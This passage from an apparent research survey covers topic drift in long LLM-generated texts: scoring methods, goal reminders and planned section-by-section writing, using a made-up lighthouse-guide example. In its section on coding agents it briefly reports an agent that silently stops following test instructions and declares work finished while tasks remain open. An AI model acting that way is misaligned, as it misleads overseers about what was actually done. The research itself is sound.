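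If a classifier guides the writing, a different scorer should measure the result. The writing method favors any wording the classifier scores highly, including wording it misclassifies, so using the same classifier for both would make the measurement circular.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that reads the request and a window and answers questions about them. It is the only one of these scorers that can assess the goal directly. Yes-or-no questions from a checklist seem safer than a rating out of 100. In one condition that Aksoy and colleagues tested, 78% of GPT-4o's ratings were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76, which are the edges of the bands in the instructions.

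A judge that sees only one window of the text may miss that passage's purpose. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) describes three solutions: score each chapter with a summary of the earlier ones and average the results, update a running score after each chapter, or judge a summary of the whole book. The first is best for measuring drift because it keeps a separate score for each chapter. But if a story has drifted towards shipwrecks, the summary could make another shipwreck look appropriate, so the judge should also see the original request every time.

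Language-model judges may be unreliable on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human experts on 1,944 items, including research reports, surveys and stories, averaging about 9,250 tokens. Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, the judges agreed with the experts 56% of the time on average, where guessing between two texts would give 50%. The best combination reached 67%. Newer models may do better, but general ability did not guarantee better judging in this study, as GPT-5.2 did worse than several other models.

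One of their cases roughly illustrates the difference between topic and goal. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecular orientation was uncertain. The answer, about 12,000 tokens long, covered field simulation in general and gave only a few sentences to the uncertain orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A judge might similarly overrate a guide that describes lighthouse equipment at length without explaining how to service it.

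Giving the judges a rubric raised agreement from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it on medical reviews and the content of scientific surveys. Length had no consistent effect either. Some judges were also highly sensitive to the order of two texts. Swapping them produced contradictory verdicts in 11% to 79% of pairs, depending on the model and the task. Scoring one window at a time avoids this problem.

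*RAVEL* (2026) reports much better results. Its judge, which had a rubric and a high-quality reference text, agreed with human preferences in 88% to 92% of cases on four writing tasks. The reference mattered most, with a gain of 36% on end-to-end writing. Chen and colleagues also found that references helped on average, but by only about 5 points. For the lighthouse guide, a good human manual could serve as the reference, but it should not also be part of the control. The judge may also mark down a guide merely for being organised differently from the manual.

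An overall quality score is a poor substitute for asking whether the text meets its goal. In a study by He and colleagues, a judge rated stories on six qualities, including relevance, and was told to ignore the requested length. Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.7% both with and without their method. Three people then rated a sample of long texts for following instructions, without knowing their source, and gave 8.4 out of 10 with the method and 5.2 without it. Length probably explains much of this gap, but an average over six qualities could hide a loss of relevance just as easily.

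Before relying on a judge, one should compare its labels with people's labels on a few dozen windows, including some borderline ones. A judge that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong, which is the warning in the title of *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). It also helps to keep each person's labels, because people will disagree about drift in borderline windows. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found, for summaries of code and code changes, that merging the labels of people who disagree often makes judges appear to match or surpass humans.

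### Factual decay is a different problem

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, introduced a "semantic drift score" that measures whether a text states correct facts first and incorrect ones later. They split a text into N single facts and label each as correct or incorrect. For every possible split after the first k facts, they average two proportions, and the score is the highest average:

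SD = maxₖ ½ · (share of the first k facts that are correct + share of the other N − k that are incorrect)

The drift point is the k with the highest score. In the paper's example, 88% of the first eight facts are correct and 78% of the rest are incorrect, so the score is the average of the two, 0.83. The score is 1 when every correct fact comes before every incorrect one, and it is expected to be about 0.5 when there is no clear order.

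LLaMa2-70B had an average drift score of 0.78 on 500 short biographies of about 255 tokens each. This average overstates the drift because the formula picks the most favourable split. About 45% of the facts were correct overall, and a text with that share would score roughly 0.78 if its first fact were correct and the rest were in random order. Two further checks give better evidence. With at least three facts required on each side of the split, 45% of the biographies still scored above 0.75. When the facts of high-scoring biographies were shuffled, on average fewer than 2% of the shuffles scored as high. Many of the texts therefore did tend to put correct facts before incorrect ones, and the paper went on to test stopping early as a remedy.

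But factual decay and leaving the topic can occur separately. A biography with an invented school, career and marriage is still about its subject, while the shipwreck chapters could be off topic and accurate in every detail. The score can't distinguish these cases because true but irrelevant facts are labeled incorrect. In one of the paper's examples, a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea includes the statement that Mariah Carey is a singer, which counts as an error.

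The formula works for topic drift if the labels record only relevance. In the made-up lighthouse example, we can label windows above the control's 5th percentile as on topic and those below it as off topic. The best split comes after window 5, with four of the first five windows on topic and all of the last five off topic, for a score of 0.9. Unlike the two-window rule, this method requires the finished text, so it can find where drift began only after generation ends.

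## Repeating the goal in the context

The simplest remedy for drift is re-injection, inserting the goal or topic into the context again during generation. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can stop it every 1,000 tokens, insert a reminder and let it continue. A chatbot user can get much the same effect by asking for the lighthouse guide one chapter at a time and restating the goal each time.

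### Choosing a reminder

A reminder can restate the whole prompt, a one-line goal or the list of remaining tasks. Repeating the whole prompt leaves nothing out, and Li and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, which boosts attention to the system prompt. But most of a long prompt is irrelevant to the next page. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source program in which a language model edits files and runs commands. Bui rejects repeating the whole system prompt every few turns as a waste of tokens.

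A one-line goal for a guide, such as "Explain to a new keeper how to service the lamp, the lens and the fog signal", uses few tokens. But it doesn't include what the guide has already covered, so the model might start on the lamp again on page 30. A list of remaining tasks prevents this, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to setting persistent goals for the company's coding agent, recommends stating the desired outcome, how to verify it and what must not change along the way. A reminder for the lighthouse guide along these lines might be:

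> After reading this guide, a new keeper can service the lamp, the lens and the fog signal without help. The guide still needs a fog signal section and a safety checklist. Include a shipwreck only if it teaches something about maintenance.

Reminders usually go at the end of the context, immediately before the text they should influence. *ContextEcho* compared a reminder in a recent user message with one in the system prompt. On a scale from 0 to 3, four Claude models scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher with the recent message. However, the two reminders differed in role as well as position, so position alone may not explain the difference.

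A message's role marks whether it comes from the system, the user or the model itself. Bui reports that models followed reminders noticeably better in the user role than in the system role, but gives no figures. OpenDev still uses the system role for its advice after a failed command. Other products also differ in the role they use. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains how to add system messages late in a conversation. In ThomasK33 (2026), *feat(goals): long-horizon auto-continuation with budgets*, a programmer adapted Codex's goal feature for another coding tool and replaced its developer role with visible user messages. Because there is so little published evidence, it makes sense to try both roles on the model being used.

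A system can insert reminders on a schedule, such as one per chapter, or only when scoring detects that the text has drifted off topic. Scheduled reminders need no scoring and can come before any drift. Waiting for drift saves tokens, but the reminder comes late. In the worked example, the two-window rule would trigger one only at the end of window 7, after more than 2,000 words about shipwrecks.

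### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose a 100-token reminder follows every 1,000 tokens of text. This adds 10% to the length of the context. After 10,000 tokens of text there are ten reminders, and under uniform attention their share is

1,000 / (100 + 1,000 + 10,000) ≈ 9%

where the 100 is the original prompt. Without reminders, the prompt alone would have 100/10,100, or about 1%.

If a reminder of r tokens follows every n tokens of text, the reminders' share of the context approaches r/(n + r) and does not shrink as the text grows. A 100-token reminder every 500 tokens would raise the share to about 17% but add 20% to the length. A 20-token reminder every 1,000 tokens would hold the share at only about 2%.

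Trained models don't attend to all tokens equally, so ten copies of a sentence probably don't have ten times the effect of one. Distance may matter more than the number of copies. If a reminder's influence faded as the prompt's did in Xiang's measurements, with an exponent of about 0.6, a reminder 1,000 tokens back would have roughly four times the influence of an equally long prompt 10,000 tokens back. Xiang did not test reminders, so this is only a rough guide.

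The arithmetic also assumes that dilution causes the drift. When a user's later requests pull the text away from the goal, as in Kruthof's experiments, a reminder still competes with those requests even if it gets a large share of attention.

### An argument that drift levels off

*Drift No More?* tested reminders directly and proposed an explanation of why drift in conversations might stop growing. At each turn, the test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, received the same conversation, and GPT-4.1 was also conditioned on the original goal. The measure of drift was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions:

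Dₜ = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the test model's probability for token y, p(y) is GPT-4.1's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the test model assigns high probability to tokens that GPT-4.1 rates very unlikely.

The paper describes how this number changes from one turn to the next with a recurrence:

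Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The function g is the systematic tendency to drift further or to return, η is bounded random noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is positive at low divergence and negative at high divergence, the conversation settles around an equilibrium D\*, where the expected change is zero.

One experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines, with three open models playing customers who had fixed goals. With the goal restated at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell from 5.83 to 5.39 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 6.82 to 6.38 for Qwen2-7B and from 6.88 to 6.07 for LLaMA-3.1-70B. Ratings from a judge model that was given the goal also rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

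In the other experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns, with reminders at turns 3 and 6. They had to produce three bullet points in a formal tone while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. The equilibrium estimate comes from fitting a straight line to the change in divergence, ΔD = a + bD, which gives D\* = −a/b. The scale of the estimates below suggests that they belong to this rewriting task.

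| Model | D\* without reminders | D\* with reminders | Slope b without | Slope b with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.96 | −1.25 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 14.8 | 15.7 | −1.05 | −1.01 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.4 | 17.6 | −1.43 | −2.44 |

The paper highlights the fall from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and calls the downward shift consistent, although the estimate for the 70B model rose.

The slopes are also weak evidence for a restoring force. If divergence were pure noise around a fixed average, an unusually high value would tend to be followed by an ordinary one, and the expected slope would be −1. Most of the fitted slopes are close to that. The slope of −2.44 implies that each turn multiplies any deviation from the equilibrium by 1 − 2.44 = −1.44, so the divergence would swing more and more widely instead of settling at 17.6. Each line seems to be fitted to only seven points,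 one for each step between the eight turns, so a slope like this could easily be due to chance.

The paper also derives a bound on the distance from equilibrium:

|Dₜ − D\*| ≤ λᵗ · |D₀ − D\*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

where λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. When reminders outweigh noise, the last term is negative. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, it is −2. The first term shrinks towards zero over time, so the bound would eventually require a distance below zero, which is impossible.

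In a linear version of the recurrence, a reminder of strength δ at every turn lowers the equilibrium divergence by δ/(1 − λ), so reminders do not always bring the divergence closer to the old equilibrium. The effect of a single reminder shrinks by the factor λ each turn. Since λ = 1 + b, a slope b near −1 would mean that the benefit of one reminder is gone after a single turn. The bound is at most illustrative, as the paper itself says.

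The choice of reference model also makes divergence a doubtful measure of drift. In the customer simulations, divergence stayed within a narrow band from early turns to late ones, so much of it probably reflects a constant difference between the two models, which reminders would not remove. If both models strayed from the goal in the same way, the measure would show no drift. The judge's ratings are better evidence that reminders helped, because the judge compared each reply with the goal.

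### Drift in real coding sessions

*ContextEcho*, first released in May 2026 and later extended, studied much longer interactions. Its 57 sessions came from real work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex and had between 28 and 2,484 user turns. At several points in each session, the researchers copied the context, asked the model a question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the test questions never entered the original session.

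The main questions were about the model itself, such as its favourite programming language. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3, with 3 for the detached manner of a standard assistant. The researchers then replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure, and asked the same questions again. Drift was the difference between the two scores.

Both contexts were equally long, so dilution alone should produce little difference. Shuffled sessions and unrelated real sessions shifted the answers about as much as the actual session did. The shift seems to have come from filling the context with real agent work, rather than from the context's length or particular history.

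The drift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. In more frequent measurements of four older Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step, Haiku 4.5 by step 5 and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift in 1,500 steps. Compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary, did not reset the drift, and the average change across 169 compactions was −0.03 points.

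The size of the drift is much less certain than its timing. With the main judge, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.17 points. Across judges from five model families, it ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, so even its direction depended on the judge. The judges agreed, however, on which of four models drifted more. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so the choice of model can matter far more than the length of the session.

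Li and colleagues saw compliance with system prompts fall over eight rounds, while both newer studies found drift that soon levelled off. These results are compatible if most of the change happens early. Drift in speaking style may level off because the style can only change so far, but a text can keep moving to new subjects. The lighthouse guide could move from shipwrecks to whaling to the price of lamp oil while its topic score stayed at zero in every window, so a steady score is reassuring only if it is also high. Neither newer study followed the topic of a single long text, so it remains unknown whether drift levels off in that case.

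### Why one reminder lasted and another faded

*ContextEcho* also compared several kinds of reminder. One restated the session's original goal word for word and asked the model to keep working towards it. Its effect faded over the next 100 or so messages. Another, about 78 tokens long, told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, asked for shell commands on a single line, and included an example request with the reply "ls". This reminder kept scores near the maximum over the same span. Repeating either reminder every 30 messages made little difference.

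This result is weak evidence against goal reminders because the test gave them little chance of success. The questions measured persona, and the restated goal contained nothing about persona, while the successful exchange contained instructions for answering exactly the kind of question that followed. A goal reminder might have done well if the researchers had measured whether the agent was still working on the right task.

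To test how much the exchange's content mattered, they tried placebos with the same four-message structure but unrelated instructions and examples. The scores below are for Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions, with one judge.

| Inserted messages | Average score, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: write short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: convert units | 2.00 |
| Placebo: write numbered lists | 2.16 |
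| Persona reminder with an example reply | 2.91 |
| Same instructions without the example, at the start and again just before the question | 2.99 |

Even an exchange about unit conversions raised the score by almost half a point, so part of the benefit comes from any short, orderly interruption. The remaining 0.9 points came from the content. The example reply was not necessary, since repeating the instructions without it worked slightly better. But the repeated instructions always came directly before the question, so their score doesn't show that their effect would last.

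The content of the exchange hardly affected how often Claude Sonnet 5 followed output formats. It complied with four strict formats that the example had not shown 82% of the time without a reminder, 90% with the persona exchange, and 89% with the unit-conversion placebo. Most of the gain from each exchange was gone after about 100 messages.

An experiment on staying on topic would need the same controls. A reminder about lighthouse maintenance might bring the guide back on topic partly because it interrupts the shipwreck stories, which a reminder of equal length about punctuation would also do.

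### Reminders and task lists in coding agents

Developers of coding agents have used re-injection the most, but they publish few measurements. Bui found that OpenDev's agent would follow an instruction such as "always run the tests after editing" for a while, then silently stop. This happened consistently in sessions with more than 15 tool calls (requests to read files, run commands and so on).

OpenDev now checks for eight conditions before each call to the model. For example, a reminder appears when the agent reads five files in a row without acting, fails to retry after an error, or declares the work finished while tasks remain open. In the last case, the reminder lists the open tasks. Bui reports that specific advice, such as reading a changed file again before editing it, worked much better than a general "try again".

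*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested triggered reminders with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model attempted each of 200 coding tasks twice, once without reminders and once with a program that could insert a reminder after any tool result. The reminders reduced errors in all four categories counted, including ignoring a tool's feedback and making changes the evidence did not support.

Luo and colleagues also distinguish reminders by how long they should apply. A limit on which files the agent may change holds for the whole task, while advice about one failed test concerns only the next decision and could mislead the agent later. In the lighthouse guide, the goal applies on every page, but the reminder to "finish the section on the foghorn's air compressor" should be removed once the model has finished it.

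A goal stored outside the context may have no effect, because the model may never look it up. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent had relevant notes and instructions for using them, but never consulted the notes in 114 turns. When software put the notes into the context, the agent used them. The study had only a few runs.

Codex's goal feature puts the goal into the context automatically. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, notes that it seems to work mainly through prompts inserted at the end of a turn. According to OpenAI, these prompts restate the goal and require the agent to check it against evidence, such as test results, before declaring success. This check may be as valuable as the repetition. For the lighthouse guide, the equivalent would be to ask the model before each chapter which of the keeper's tasks the text already explains, with page references.

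An agent can also write its own reminders. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes how the agent Manus created a to-do file and rewrote it after each step. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, which left the original request far back in the context. Each rewrite put the remaining goals at the end again. Ji calls this recitation and credits it with reducing drift, but reports no comparison with runs that didn't use it.

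Unlike a fixed reminder, a recited list can pick up the model's drift, because the model writes the list itself. If the model has started treating shipwrecks as part of the guide, it may add "describe the rescue" as the next item. The original request should therefore stay attached to the list, where the model cannot edit it.

Newer models may need fewer reminders of their goal. Claude Code used to remind the model of its goal every five turns, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026). As models improved, reminders of the to-do list made them stick to it even when they should have changed course, so Anthropic replaced the list with a more flexible tool. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) lists "repeat yourself" among outdated advice. The company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models without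 a measurable loss on its coding tests. This result may not apply to a model writing a 10,000-word guide, because the advice mostly concerned duplicate instructions about tools, and a coding agent gets constant feedback from files and tests that the writing model lacks.

### How reminders fail

Sometimes the model responds to the reminder instead of obeying it. Some of OpenDev's early reminders appeared at every step, and the agent got stuck in a loop of reacting to them. Bui solved this by showing a reminder about unfinished tasks at most twice and one about an error at most three times. In prose, the model is likely to open a chapter with something like "Returning to our main subject, lighthouse maintenance". Telling the model not to mention the reminder may help, as may searching the finished text for such sentences.

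A reminder can also have unintended effects. In *ContextEcho*, the persona reminder without an example restored the assistant's manner but also led the model to add explanations, so it followed the instruction to output only a single command about 30% of the time. Adding the example raised this to at least 93%.

A harder problem arises when the reminder contradicts the recent text. After three pages of shipwrecks, the context contains one paragraph pointing to maintenance and a hundred sentences pointing to shipwrecks. With the made-up odds used earlier, a reminder as strong as the original request would offset only about ten of those sentences. A real model may give an explicit instruction more weight than this, but it may also mix the two topics, for instance in a chapter on how wrecked ships could have been maintained.

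It is probably better to delete the text back to the last good window, insert the reminder there and generate again. For agents, Ji instead recommends keeping failed actions in the context so that the model can learn from them. But a failed action usually comes with an error message, which an off-topic page lacks.

Reminders can also conflict with what the user wants. If the person who ordered the guide later asks for a chapter on famous wrecks, a program that keeps repeating the original goal will work against that request. Anthropic found that its models could usually work out what a user wanted from conflicting instructions, but needed more reasoning to do so. Anyone who changes the goal therefore has to update the reminder too.

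Unnecessary insertions may also harm stronger models more. *REM* (2026) studied notes from past coding sessions rather than goals. Notes that helped mid-level agents lowered the strongest agents' scores by several points, and delaying or withdrawing notes improved results by avoiding this harm.

The cost of a reminder depends mostly on where it goes. Providers charge less for text already in the KV cache, and any change to the context invalidates the cache from that point on. Ji gives 2025 prices for Claude Sonnet of $0.30 per million cached tokens and $3 per million uncached ones. At those prices, appending a 100-token reminder to a cached context of 10,000 tokens costs about 0.3 cents in input. Inserting the same reminder at the beginning costs about 3 cents, because the model has to process everything again. Deleting an expired reminder costs less than that, since the model only has to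 reprocess the text after it.

Recitation uses more tokens because the model has to generate the list each time. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Schmid reports that rewriting the to-do file wasted about 30% of the tokens in early versions of Manus. Schmid instead recommends a separate planning agent, whose plan is added to the context only when the main agent needs it.

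## Writing from a plan, one section at a time

To write from a plan, the model first produces an outline, then writes each section in a separate call. For each call, a program builds a new context from the original request, the section's aim and a short record of the earlier sections. This leaves out most of the earlier text, whereas a reminder adds the goal to a context that still contains all of it.

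Suppose the lighthouse guide has ten sections of 1,000 words, or about 1,300 tokens each. With made-up lengths, the context for section 7 might look like this:

| Part | Content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Write a guide that lets a new keeper service the lamp, the lens and the fog signal without help | 100 |
| Outline | Ten section titles, each with a one-line aim | 500 |
| Record | Already explained: the wick, the fuel, cleaning the lens, how the horn sounds. Still owed: why water collects in the air tank (promised in section 6), a safety checklist | 400 |
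| Task | Section 7, the air compressor. The keeper should be able to drain the tank, check the belt and find a leak. 1,000 words | 100 |

By the end of section 7, the request and the task make up 200 of 2,400 tokens, so they would get about 8% of the attention if it were uniform. In a guide written in one go, the request would be 100 of 9,200 tokens, or about 1%. It is also easier to judge whether the next sentence fits the task than whether it fits the request. Almost anything about lighthouses might help a new keeper, but a description of a shipwreck doesn't belong in instructions for draining an air tank.

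Leaving out the earlier pages also limits how far a digression can spread. If section 6 digresses into a shipwreck, that passage can't make shipwrecks more probable in section 7 unless the record mentions the shipwreck.

### From outlines to records

The approach predates current chatbots. Re3, from 2022, wrote stories by repeatedly putting the plan and the current state of the story into the prompt. In 2023, DOC added a more detailed outline and a controller that kept the text close to the outline. RecurrentGPT, from the same year, imitated an older type of neural network by carrying a written memory from passage to passage. According to *Planning Beyond Text* (2026), mistakes in the early steps of such methods tend to spread to later steps, and a rigid outline makes complex revisions difficult.

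Few studies of planned writing measure theme directly. In *Long Story Generation via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory*, Shi, Huang and Feng (2025) blamed theme drift on models losing track of earlier outlines. Their system permanently stores the topic, the main characters and the main goal, and retrieves them at every stage. Readers compared pairs of stories, each at least 10,000 words long. In the comparison with DOC, readers judged that the new system's stories kept their theme in 89% of ratings, against 62% for DOC's stories. They judged that DOC's stories matched the premise in only 23% of ratings, so a story could apparently keep one theme without following the request.

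The size of these gaps means little because Shi and colleagues ran DOC on GPT-3.5 without its controller, while their own system could also use the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. RecurrentGPT scored 0% for both theme and readability, which looks more like a failed run than drift off topic.

### Contradictions as a measure

Most recent work counts contradictions instead. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. In a typical error, a hospital file names a patient Michael Johnson and an identity card later names him Robert Wilson. A judge model, o4-mini, must quote the conflicting passages. The benchmark sorts errors into 19 subtypes under five headings: timeline and plot, characters, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words.

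Factual details and timelines accounted for most errors. Stories usually established a fact 15% to 30% of the way through. The paper reports that most contradictions appeared 40% to 60% of the way through, though its averages for six of the seven subtypes it lists are somewhat earlier, between 34% and 49%. Contradictions about geography came on average 31% of the story's length after the original fact, while confusions of perspective came only 5% after it. A record of earlier chapters could therefore help with geography, but confusion of perspective needs a check within the passage.

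In two Qwen models, the passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole. This fits the earlier evidence that models become less certain as they build on their own output.

| System | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning, direct | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | 0.31 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 0.52 | 8,929 |
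| LongWriter-Zero, trained for long output | 0.67 | 13,393 |
| SuperWriter, several planning and revision steps | 0.67 | 6,036 |
| DOME, changing outline and knowledge graph | 1.03 | 8,399 |

Strong models writing directly made fewer errors than the two planned systems. But the table compares combinations of model and method, so it can't show whether planning helped or hurt any particular model. The checker found only 550 of 1,000 errors that the researchers had planted, compared with 171 for two professional novelists, so the true error rates are probably higher than reported.

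The larger problem for this report is that none of the 19 subtypes covers leaving the topic, so a guide that turned into shipwreck stories could get a perfect score of zero. The closest subtype is the "abandoned plot element", a thread that the story starts but never resolves.

### Tracking the state of a story

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, compared planned and direct writing on the same models. They argue that an outline alone is too coarse, because it can't contain details that the model adds in chapter 3 and must stay consistent with in chapter 9.

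Their system, NSTAgent, first writes a premise of about 300 words and an outline with a description and target length for each chapter. The outline then stays fixed. Each chapter's prompt contains the request, the whole outline, the current state and the chapter's task, but no earlier prose. The state has three parts:

- A snapshot of each character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. The model replaces the whole snapshot when something changes.
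- Past events that are not in the outline but may matter later.
- Future requirements, such as a clue that the story still has to explain.

The model can search or reread earlier chapters while it writes. It submits the finished chapter to a tool that rejects any that are more than 20% over or under the target length. The model then updates the state.

The closest competitor used the same outline but replaced the state with a free-text summary that the model rewrote after every chapter. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words, for 100 prompts at the shorter length and 50 at the longer one. At 100,000 words, the judge counted only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words, because judges list far too few errors when they check a whole book.

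| Model and target length | Direct | Outline and summary | Outline and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 10,000 words | 9.3 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 100,000 words | not run | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 10,000 words | 8.0 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 100,000 words | not run | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For the stronger model, a plain summary was good enough at 10,000 words, and the structured state helped only in longer stories. Wan and Chen attribute the gains mainly to the state, but their ablation with DeepSeek at 20,000 words doesn't clearly support this. Removing the state raised errors from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing the tools for rereading and correcting earlier chapters raised them to 9.8. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna fit that explanation better, because it hardly ever searched and still improved at the longer lengths.

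The judge found all 120 explicit contradictions that the researchers planted, but it also reported contradictions of the targeted type in 25% of control pairs that contained none. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing methods than as totals.

The state also grows, and in one 100,000-word story it reached 18,500 words. A 100-token request would be less than half a percent of such a context, so the state can reintroduce the dilution it was meant to avoid. But the chapter's task still comes at the end of the prompt, next to the new text, and that position probably matters more than the dilution.

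### Checking a scene before recording it

NSTAgent records whatever the model has just written. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check between writing and recording. It writes one scene at a time and keeps two memories. The static memory holds the premise, the rules of the world, the characters' fixed attributes, the style and the instructions. The dynamic memory holds events, relationships, the timeline and unresolved threads.

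Before each scene, ConWriter lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. It then checks the draft against these lists and rewrites only the sentences that violate them. Once no serious violation remains, it adds the scene to its dynamic memory. It uses a measure of the model's uncertainty to pick out risky scenes for extra checking.

In the lighthouse guide, section 7 might require that section 6 has introduced the air tank, and forbid any change to the pressure limit section 6 gives. The list of forbidden changes could presumably also rule out accounts of wrecks, although the experiments measured only consistency.

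The test used 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, three models and three minimum lengths, with o4-mini as the judge. The scores are again errors per 10,000 words.

| Model | Minimum words | Direct | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3,000 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 6,000 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 12,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3,000 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
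| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6,000 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12,000 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3,000 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 12,000 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

ConWriter was never worse than direct generation, but some of the differences rest on very few errors. For GPT-5.4-nano at 12,000 words, the paper reports a 59% reduction, but the scores and story lengths suggest that this was a drop from two errors in 20 stories to one. The result for DeepSeek at 3,000 words is more convincing, with a drop from about ten errors to one.

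ConWriter's stories were also often longer. At the top length, they averaged 16,500 words, compared with 12,500 for GPT-5.4-nano. If the judge misses a larger share of errors in longer texts, the extra length lowers ConWriter's score.

Scores from the two studies are not comparable. Li, Yang and colleagues report 0.66 errors at 12,000 words for direct writing by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For direct writing by the same model, Wan and Chen report 6.2 or 9.3 errors at 10,000 words, depending on how they count. Most of the difference probably comes from the judges and their instructions.

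### Training a model to plan for itself

A model can also learn to plan without an outside program. *LongWriter-Zero* trained Qwen2.5-32B on another 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, reports and academic papers, and then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each request, and training favoured those that scored above their group's average.

The score gave equal weight to three parts. The first rewarded answers within the expected range of lengths, and a text half the minimum length got half the reward. The second came from a model trained on human preferences about writing. The third checked the format and penalised repetition. No part separately scored whether the text stayed on topic, though the writing score was meant to favour text relevant to the goal.

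The model also had to plan in a thinking section before it wrote. On Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests, a version without the extra pretraining had an Elo rating (a score based on wins against other models) of 1,221 with this planning and 668 without it. On another benchmark, WritingBench, that version scored 8.12 out of 10 with planning and 8.04 without it. Only 40% of the Arena-Write requests called for more than 2,000 words. The Arena-Write judge was Qwen2.5-72B, also the starting point for the writing reward model, so the model may have learned to write text that this particular judge rates highly. Human raters preferred the finished model to two larger ones, but they didn't compare versions with and without planning.

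An internal plan is also limited in a long text because every page is added after it in the context. By the last chapter, the plan is nearly as far back as the request.

### How drift returns

A plan can itself be off topic. If the outline of the lighthouse guide includes a chapter on famous wrecks, the model will write that chapter, and every check against the outline will pass. *ConvergeWriter* (2025), a system that builds articles from collected sources, tells the model to discard tangential material when it writes the outline. But the same prompt puts logical flow ahead of completeness, which might lead a model to drop the fog signal because it fits awkwardly between the lens and the paintwork. Testing each line of the outline against the topic and goal statements, and checking that the lines together cover all three pieces of equipment, is safer. Reading ten lines takes a minute, and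 a mistake found at this stage is easy to fix.

The record can go wrong even when the outline is right. In one of Wan and Chen's stories, a magic stone sang in chapters 2 and 3. Over successive updates, the rolling summary changed the singing to humming, then stated that the stone had never sung. Chapter 8 then described the stone as singing for the first time since an earlier event. The summary was 2,644 words long, so the error wasn't caused by a lack of space. A theme could be lost gradually in the same way. After six rewrites, "teaches a new keeper to service the lamp" might well have become "describes life at the lighthouse".

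A structured state avoids this gradual paraphrase but can preserve a mistake. In another story, NSTAgent renamed Bishop Armitage to Bishop Haldane in chapter 4, recorded the new name and kept it to the end. An off-topic detail could be worse than a wrong name, because once it is in the list of future requirements, the later text can be required to include it. The same can happen with a to-do list that an agent writes for itself. Each new requirement should therefore pass the goal test before it enters the list.

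A text can also fail as a whole even when every section fits its aim. The guide could explain the lamp, the lens and the fog signal well but never say in what order to service them on a foggy morning. *STORYTELLER* (2025) tries to prevent gaps between chapters by planning each chapter's opening and closing events with its neighbours in view. This helps adjacent chapters join up, but a thread can still disappear over a longer distance. NSTAgent keeps an explicit list of open threads, but this made almost no difference with GPT-5.6 Luna at 100,000 words, where the rate of abandoned plot elements was 1.90, against 1.94 with the rolling summary. The list helped somewhat more with DeepSeek, where the rate was 0.85 against 1.18.

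### Whether strong models still gain from an outside plan

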